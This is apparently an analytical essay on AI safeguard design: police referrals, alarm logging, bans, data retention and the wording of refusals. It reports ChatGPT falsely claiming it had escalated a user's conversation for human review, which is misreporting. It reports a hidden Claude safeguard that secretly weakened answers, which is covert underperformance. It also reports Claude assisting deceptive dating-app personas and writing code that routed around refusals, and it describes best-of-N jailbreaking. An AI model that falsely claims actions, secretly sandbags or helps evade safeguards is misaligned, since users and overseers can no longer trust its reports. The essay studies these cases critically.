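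The province filed its own suit in San Francisco that month. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports the central allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the police and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, better training for reviewers would not have changed the outcome, because their superiors made the decision. The province also says that OpenAI refused its request for the chat records.

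Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. An advocate for AI regulation told the agency that the bill's effect would depend on the details. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted.

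OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or type of threat. It also didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these numbers.

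OpenAI's regular statistics, on its *Trust & transparency* page, list 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no count of violence referrals. Other companies may disclose even less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, says that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so.

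### The cost of reporting too much

A company could avoid another missed warning by referring far more people, but planned attacks are so rare that most of the extra referrals would be mistakes. Suppose 10 million users discuss violence in a year and 10 of them are planning an attack. Under strict criteria, the company refers 5 of the 10 and 0.001% of the others, or 100 people. Under looser criteria, it refers 8 of the 10 but also 0.01% of the others, or 1,000 people. The looser criteria add 3 correct referrals and 900 mistaken ones, or 300 mistakes for each additional attacker referred.

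Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. Many people would accept 300 mistaken phone calls to give the police a chance to stop one shooting, but far fewer would accept 300 armed visits, some of them to people in a mental health crisis. A company doesn't control how the police respond, so it should consider the likely response in each country before it sends them anything.

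One referral in 2026 shows how useful the practice can be. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. The woman told deputies he had kept contacting her by phone and text, and they arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) recounts the case from American press reports.

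Another referral is harder to judge. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

An officer in the Florida case also noted that the file contained only the user's side of the conversation. Leaving out the chatbot's replies does little to protect privacy, since the user's own messages are usually the most revealing part, and it can make the record misleading. Police would need to know if the chatbot had proposed a violent story or encouraged an angry user to continue. A referral should normally include enough of the replies to show what the user was answering.

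Users lose privacy even when nobody calls the police, because a reviewer still reads the conversation. Sarah, a reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's article, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. People who expect a reviewer to read their conversations may stop confiding in a chatbot, including some whom it could have persuaded to get help. Varadarajan and colleagues found that some people already turn to AI because they fear telling a professional.

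Therapists face a similar problem. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Florida case, draws this comparison and warns that users who censor themselves may hide the risks companies want to find. It adds that US law lets companies disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but doesn't set a specific safety standard. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger.

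Nobody has measured how many people stop confiding, so this is not a decisive argument against referrals. Companies could inform the debate by publishing how many referrals they made to the police and how many of those the police found to be unfounded.

### Telling a parent or trusted contact

Messaging someone the user knows is less drastic than calling the police. Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's may get an email, text or phone notification if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. A trained reviewer checks the case first. Parents can't read the conversation and receive only the information they need to keep their child safe. Adults can name a trusted contact to receive similar notices.

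The adult version has the user's consent, because they chose the contact in advance, probably when they were calmer. A mistaken message to a friend is also less likely to cause lasting harm than a mistaken police visit. But the feature doesn't help people who never set it up, who probably include some of the most isolated. A user who turned to AI to avoid burdening others may not want to name anyone.

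A teenager may be in distress about something happening at home, so a reviewer who sees signs of abuse should look for another adult or a child-protection service instead of automatically notifying the linked parent. This is one reason to have a person check the case, even though the check delays the message.

A trusted contact is a poor choice when the user threatens somebody else. A friend may be unable to stop the user, and could be the person in danger. In these cases, the useful alternatives to a referral are to have staff investigate further and to limit the conversation. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

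### Promising only what the system does

A chatbot can do harm by claiming that it has brought in a person when it hasn't. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

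When Brooks realised what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added another manually. A few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

These claims had no basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't trigger a human review or see whether an automatic flag existed. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the claims were so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left.

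Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, and its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back twice with more detail and still saw no sign that anyone had understood the report. An escalation channel therefore needs staff who can recognise a serious case, as well as a button that sends it to them.

A false promise is dangerous because someone who believes that a reviewer is already reading their messages has less reason to call a helpline, tell a friend or contact the company another way. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

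A model can accurately say "I have reported this" only if the system has a reporting function, the model has used it, and the function has confirmed that the report went through. Developers should ensure that a model promises only what its system does. If the model gets a confirmation, it can say that it sent the report, but not that somebody will read it within an hour, unless the company guarantees that. If the system has no reporting function, the model should say so and explain how the user can contact the company directly.

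The same rule applies to promises of privacy. A model that can't see automatic flags shouldn't assure a user that nobody will read the conversation, because a reviewer might. It can explain that the company's systems may flag some conversations for staff to review, and that it doesn't know whether this one was flagged.

Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Without that list, a model trained before a company introduced trusted contacts might wrongly deny that the feature exists, which could also keep a user from getting help they had arranged.

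## Recording the event and acting on the account later

Most alarms don't justify bringing in a person straight away. A system can instead answer the request and record the alarm, and the company can check later whether the account needs attention. By then the company has more evidence than one message can provide, but the user already has the answer.

### When recording is enough

Recording suits requests where a single answer does little harm. One fake product review does minor damage, but an account that asks for a thousand is probably running a fraud. Recording also suits alarms that are very weak evidence of misuse. With the illustrative figures used earlier, answering and recording the event was the best response when the chance of real misuse was below about 1.6%.

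A record takes some privacy from a harmless user, because the company may keep the conversation and somebody may read it. The previous calculation counted this loss as zero. If we set it at 0.5 units instead, the limit falls to about 1.4%.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. An innocent user might send one odd prompt but is unlikely to send 300 versions of it from the same account. Recording the event and acting later is a poor choice when a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, because the answer can't be taken back.

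### What to put in the record

A reviewer who opens the record weeks later should be able to tell what fired, how strongly, and what the user received.

| Field | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Category | An alarm about malware and one about self-harm need different follow-up. |
| Score and threshold | Ten scores just above the threshold are weaker evidence than ten near the maximum. |
| Version of the safeguard | Retraining changes the number of alarms even if users behave as before. |
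| Model that answered | A weaker model may have given much less dangerous help. |
| Action taken | The reviewer needs to know whether the user got the content. |
| Pseudonymous user ID and request ID | These link one user's alarms without naming the user. |

OpenAI sends customers such a record when its monitoring detects signs that an agent may have misread its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a page of technical documentation, each alert contains the time, the model, the request and response IDs, and one of four types, such as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer". Another field shows whether the system registered a block, with a warning that this doesn't confirm that the response stopped. This distinction is useful because a log that records an attempted block as successful will mislead investigators.

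The alert doesn't include a score or the monitor's version number. If the number of alerts doubles in a month, the customer therefore can't tell from the alerts alone whether the agents got worse or OpenAI changed the monitor. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that organisations can have the alerts sent to their own server and track them in one place.

The record should leave out names and email addresses. OpenAI tells developers to hash them, which means replacing each with a fixed string computed from it. A plain hash of an email address offers limited protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The developer should therefore add a secret key to the calculation. The conversation text should be kept in a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. The record should also describe the alarm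 as a suspicion, as OpenAI does with the word "potentially", because a later reader may otherwise mistake it for a finding.

### Counting alarms for each user

Suppose a classifier fires on 0.5% of harmless requests, and each user sends 200 requests a month. A harmless user sets off one alarm a month on average. If the errors are independent, about 3,500 in a million harmless users will set off five or more alarms in a month, and fewer than one in a million will set off ten or more. If a tenth of another user's requests are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of those, that user will set off about 20. A threshold of ten alarms a month therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly, even though each alarm alone is weak evidence.

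Real errors aren't independent, though. The Gemini probe has a 6.7% false-positive rate on cybersecurity prompts, so a security professional who sent 200 harmless ones would set off about 13 alarms, with a better than 85% chance of reaching ten. Counting alarms filters out random errors, but systematic ones accumulate, so most of the people it wrongly flags will be specialists.

A developer can reduce this problem by counting separate conversations instead of messages, because a false positive that recurs on every turn may otherwise be counted many times. The developer can also compare users with others in the same line of work, and have a person read a sample of the flagged requests before restricting anyone.

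### Warnings, restrictions and suspension

OpenAI's general rules for GPT-5 in the API follow the usual order of warning an organisation before cutting off its access. OpenAI sorts requests by risk level. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues beyond a stated period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

For an individual user, OpenAI may first delay the answer while it runs further checks, and it sends nothing if the checks fail. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a delay of a few seconds, especially because OpenAI applies these blocks in biology and chemistry, where experts doing harmless work set off many alarms.

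The one-week warning period gives a company that didn't know one of its users was misbehaving time to find that user. It also gives a determined attacker time to move elsewhere.

### OpenAI's rules for cyber requests

OpenAI has separate rules for API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The rules depend on whether the customer attaches a "safety_identifier" (a stable code for each end user) to its requests, and whether the customer has zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them.

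| Situation | OpenAI retains the customer's data | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious request | These rules do not block it | The request may return the error "cyber_policy", even partway through a streamed answer |
| Suspicious activity above a threshold, with user identifiers | The user may temporarily lose access, after human review and warnings | OpenAI may limit that user's access |
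| Suspicious activity above a threshold, without identifiers | The whole organisation may temporarily lose access, and requests return "cyber_policy" | OpenAI may limit the whole organisation's access |

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant for 5,000 people and sends OpenAI no user identifiers. If one of them keeps asking for malware, all 5,000 could lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only that user. Identifiers don't carry over between APIs, so the company has to send the same one through each. It also has to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

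OpenAI doesn't explain why it adds single-request blocks for customers with zero data retention, but it's probably because it can't go back and read their traffic. A company that keeps data can wait for a pattern before acting, but without that record it has to rely more on the current message. These customers therefore gain privacy but probably have more requests blocked by mistake.

OpenAI acknowledges that its rules may affect legitimate security research while it calibrates them. A customer who thinks a restriction is wrong and can't wait for the seven-day period to end can contact support.

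### Bans and appeals

The number of accounts Anthropic bans has risen quickly. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

These totals are a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because they also include accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for signing up from an unsupported location. For comparison, Anthropic had enough detail to analyse the techniques of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

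No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who lose their accounts, quotes Anthropic's appeal figures for the second half of 2025. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of those appealed. This rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because operators of fake accounts can appeal too, many honest users never do, and the same company judges both the ban and the appeal. Independent reviewers reading a random sample of bans would provide a better measure.

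### What later review has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that a check on single requests could hardly have caught. One person used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European export controls. The work consisted of price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the user also had Claude help with briefings that openly described sending goods through a third country to avoid the controls.

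In another case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. In a few conversations, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Recording those moments as alarms might have provided an early warning.

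Investigators can also discover later that a correctly blocked request was part of a larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators then found that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

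More context doesn't always settle what a user intends. In two cases involving toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to target known biological weapons, not novel compounds. Anthropic later learned that both projects belonged to state-supported programmes, and that one researcher had kept the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The projects' stated aims were largely medical. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

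These cases are good evidence that later review finds misuse that immediate checks miss, but they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and operations it never found can't appear among them. It also needed outside help with some of them. For example, a tip from an investigative group led it to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

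### When later is too late

Some attacks finish before anyone could plausibly review them. One criminal group went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a biology case, a customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour.

Closing an account later works better against schemes that need months to build a following than against data theft, because slower operations leave more time to act. For example, a French advertising company used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic closed the account before the sites had attracted much of an audience.

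Stolen credentials make it harder to act on the right account. An activist hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A system that counts alarms by account would have attributed the attacks to the keys' owners. A sudden change in an account's behaviour may therefore be a reason to contact the owner before suspending it.

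Banned users also come back, as one did with a second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The platform also started sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

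OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only part of the pattern, so there is a strong case for sharing findings, as Anthropic did with other AI companies in several of these cases.

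Even an imperfect ban makes an attacker spend time and money, and the company can use the investigation to improve its immediate checks. But it shouldn't let a dangerous answer through just because it can ban the account later.

### How long companies keep flagged conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to its commercial products. Anthropic usually deletes incognito chats within 30 days, but it can keep flagged ones longer.

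Keeping scores longer than text is sensible because a company can then spot repeated alarms without storing what the person wrote. But wrong scores are kept as long as correct ones, and most of the conversations kept because of an alarm may be harmless. A company could delete the text as soon as a stronger check clears it.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had none. The chikungunya case illustrates the reason, because the platform had used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, and its customers kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban.

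Banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept because their own rules limit who may hold or see their data. Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns without showing their staff the text.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small set of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag, with every access logged |
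| OpenAI's Safety Retention, which can replace zero retention for a customer under investigation | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer; OpenAI gets only the category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer's staff, who receive the flags |

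OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant text. Without that text, OpenAI would have to judge the appeal from little more than a label. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated analysis of a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will have to use their own staff to review the alerts. This arrangement seems reasonable for a bank, which already employs people to investigate suspicious behaviour and knows what its staff are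 supposed to be doing. It offers much less protection if the customer is misusing the model, as the chikungunya platform was. OpenAI's design handles that case better because the company still receives enough information to restrict an account.

The system is also new. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased introduction from autumn 2026, and in the meantime eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, although people often tell a chatbot things at least as private as a company's business records.

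## Wording the response and telling the user a safeguard acted

When a safeguard triggers, the user sees the reply but not the log entry, and the reply's wording can determine whether they rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. The company also has to decide whether to tell them that a safeguard acted. People may well prefer a smooth answer with hidden gaps to an honest one with the gaps marked, so the reply users like best is not necessarily the right one.

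### How users rated five kinds of reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested different replies on 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, one for each of four sensitive areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, imagining a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might imagine preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence of a crime.

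GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, in five styles:

- A direct refusal declines and adds nothing.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines the specific request but offers related information.
- A partial answer gives general information without the details that would make it usable.
- A full answer gives everything the user asked for.

Some participants got full answers to their harmless questions and a different one of the four other reply types to each malicious question. For the rest, this was reversed. Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one reply of each other type, which gave 3,840 ratings: 1,920 of full answers and 480 of each other type.

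The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Helpful | Satisfied | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

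Participants liked full answers best and partial answers clearly second best. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.5. On every measure, the negative effect of a partial answer was less than half that of a direct refusal.

Giving a reason for a refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points but its helpfulness rating by only 0.6. An explanation therefore seems worth including, but it is a poor substitute for useful information.

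### Whether the user's motive mattered

On average, the assigned motive made almost no difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was 0.023 for helpfulness and at most 0.001 for the other six reactions that the researchers analysed. But this average combines two opposite effects that cancel out. The next table gives satisfaction relative to a full answer to a harmless request. We calculated these values by adding up coefficients from another regression in the study.

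| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.3 |
| Partial answer | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Redirection | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Explained refusal | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| Direct refusal | −3.9 | −3.3 |

People with a malicious motive were slightly less satisfied with a full answer and slightly more accepting of a refusal, perhaps because they felt they deserved the refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the same regression that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but they interpret some coefficients separately that only make sense together. The regression includes a term for whether the safeguard treated the participant correctly, which the reply and the motive together determine.

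The kind of reply still mattered far more than the motive. The largest gap between motives in the table is about 0.7 points, while the gap between a full answer and a direct refusal is 3 points or more. A developer who wants to annoy fewer people should therefore improve the replies as well as the detection of bad intent.

However, developers can't use user satisfaction to decide what to withhold. Participants preferred full answers even when they were pretending to plan something harmful, and a real attacker presumably would too.

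### How far the results apply

Participants judged single replies, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user objects or asks again. They were also acting out motives, and nobody could check how seriously they took the part. A refusal would probably frustrate a person who needs an answer for work tomorrow more than a participant paid to imagine needing one.

The questions were also very mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Refusing to answer these is baffling, so the results probably exaggerate how much people dislike refusals in general. A refusal to explain how to culture a dangerous virus would surprise fewer users.

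Zheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of satisfaction was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated the match themselves right after reading the reply. Someone who dislikes a reply is likely to give it low ratings for both match and satisfaction.

### Vague answers and honest ones

The study's partial answers were deliberately vague. The researchers told GPT-4o to write replies that appeared cooperative but gave limited information, without disclosing that anything was left out. The instructions included an example sentence stating that the results of chemical reactions under varying temperatures depend on "numerous environmental factors".

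Participants noticed that these answers were incomplete, rating them 1.3 points lower than full answers on how far the chatbot had complied. But they rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason (4.4 versus 4.3). People evidently can't reliably detect concealment from a single reply, so a high transparency score doesn't prove that a response is honest.

A vague answer can do harm that a user's rating right after reading it won't detect. Suppose an IT specialist asks how companies prevent network intrusions and gets three general paragraphs. If the model says that it has left out technical detail, the specialist knows to look elsewhere. Otherwise they may conclude that the model can't offer more detail, or that none exists.

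Safe completions can withhold the same details openly, as GPT-5 did in the fireworks example. Its reply would probably count as a redirection under the study's definitions, but it contains much more useful material than the short redirections that participants disliked.

We therefore can't tell from the study why partial answers did so well. Users may have liked the information in them, the absence of any refusal, or both. An honest partial answer should do nearly as well if the information matters most, but it will satisfy users somewhat less if they mainly dislike being told no.

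OpenAI's reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful than o3, even though safe-completion training teaches a model to explain its limits. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of that honesty. A better test would show people the same partial answer with and without one sentence saying what is missing, then ask them a day later whether they had found what they needed.

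### Why models seldom gave partial answers

The researchers also examined how GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five open models replied to their 45 test questions and to 440 more that looked harmful on the surface. All nine models varied their replies, but they gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, while Claude tended to redirect.

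Reward models may be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. Partial answers often ranked last among the four restrictive replies, and several scorers ranked direct refusals first when the user had a malicious motive. A model trained on these scores would learn to avoid partial answers, which participants preferred.

A low score for a deliberately vague reply isn't necessarily a mistake. Being vague without telling the user is bad by most standards, and a reward model that penalises it might still reward an honest partial answer. Developers should check whether it does before they change the scoring. Otherwise they could teach a model to be evasive, because users rate evasive replies well.

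Most of these models also came out before OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, and OpenAI didn't change the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion until September 2025. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often current models give partial answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to say explicitly when it cannot follow an instruction, and then to do as much of the rest as it can. In one example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles and give the distance as about 150 million kilometres. A bare refusal would be unhelpful, and giving the kilometres without comment would mislead the user about what happened to their request.

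The model can acknowledge a conflict in broad terms without quoting its instructions, which a developer can mark as confidential. If a user asks whether a confidential rule exists, the model should decline to answer rather than deny it. OpenAI allows untruthful answers only as a last resort, for example when someone words a question so that even a refusal would reveal the secret.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic similarly lets Claude decline without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about the fact that it isn't helping. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, calls such openness a good rule for people too. The rule suits safeguards against misuse well, because an honest user needs to know that something is missing from the response but doesn't need to know what triggered the safeguard.

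Both documents govern the model's own behaviour. If other software weakens an answer without the model's knowledge, the model can't tell the user, so the company has a duty to do so.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard for requests to help develop frontier AI models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively than it could, and users would see no notice of this. For cybersecurity and biology requests, users could see when a less capable model took over.

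Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage, which Anthropic later replaced. The safeguard's possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

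In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't want to help other developers build powerful systems that may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule does little to stop the people most willing to break it.

The objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several:

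- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power.
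- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Some of these objections are about secrecy, and others would also apply to an open restriction. Lambert made this distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, where he found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to them, and considered the AI development safeguard the damaging part. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls the original approach a serious mistake. Howard's objection would still apply if users were notified.

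Anthropic announced the reversal the day after the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now visibly route flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal. By 11 June, Anthropic had rewritten the system card and listed the change in its changelog.

### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to develop because people can probe it to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

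This is a real advantage, but fewer mistakes don't help much if each one does more damage. Suppose the hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers and a visible one wrongly redirects 300. Using the earlier illustrative figure of 3 units lost for each harmless user who gets a weaker model, users lose 900 units under the visible safeguard. The hidden one is worse if the loss from each weakened answer is more than 9 units, slightly less than the 10 assigned to a refusal.

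A secretly weakened answer could easily be worse than a refusal. An engineer can respond to a refusal by trying another tool right away, but may spend a day testing a poor suggestion and then ask the same model why it failed.

Keeping a safeguard secret also affects users who never trigger it. Suppose that out of a million requests, the safeguard weakens 300 answers (0.03%) and another 20,000 are poor for ordinary reasons. Anyone who works on AI and gets a poor answer might suspect sabotage. They would nearly always be wrong, but they would have no way to check.

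Hidden safeguards can also mislead researchers who measure what models can do. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic could report that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts, which helps explain the gap. If a hidden safeguard had weakened those answers instead, an outside tester would have concluded that the model was worse at coding.

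Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

Hiding an intervention may still be justified in some cases, such as a short investigation of a suspected criminal, but it is much harder to justify as a permanent feature of a product that people pay for and rely on. The reversal also shows that Anthropic had a workable alternative, though one with more false positives.

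### Telling users that another model is answering

ChatGPT's router was less hidden than Fable 5's original safeguard, but it still switched models without notice, so users had to discover the switch themselves. The Decoder reports that users identified a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and apparently another for prompts that might involve something illegal. Critics complained that OpenAI wasn't open about when and why it switched models.

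| Safeguard | What changed | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, for AI development | The same model gave a less effective answer | Nothing |
| Fable 5 after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answered | A notice every time |
| ChatGPT's router in September 2025 | A different model answered one message | Nothing, unless the user asked |

Answering truthfully when asked is better than hiding the switch, but it only helps people who already suspect one. Asking was also unreliable because the router chose a model for each message, so the model that received the question might not be the one that wrote the puzzling reply. According to the technical review that The Decoder describes, prompts about the model's persona could themselves trigger a switch.

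OpenAI had a reason to be discreet. Someone who has just described a panic attack may feel rejected by a banner announcing that a safety system has taken over. A small label naming the model under each reply would avoid this, because it would have the same design whether or not the router had acted. Users could select the label to learn more.

When a misuse classifier causes the switch, a fuller notice is appropriate, because the user may want to do something about it. It could read:

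> Claude Opus 4.8 answered this message because a safety check flagged the conversation for cybersecurity. These checks sometimes flag harmless work. You can continue here, edit your message and try Fable 5 again, or report a mistake.

The notice names the general subject but not the words that triggered the classifier. It also avoids accusing the user, because most people who read it may have done nothing wrong. The software should write this notice, since the model may have no record that a switch took place. Even a brief notice gives an attacker some information, and the company has to weigh that against the notice's value to everyone else.

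### Example wordings for four alarms

These examples cover suspected misuse, factual doubt, distress and an agent's unauthorised action. Each one makes clear what the system is withholding, what it is giving and what the user can do next.

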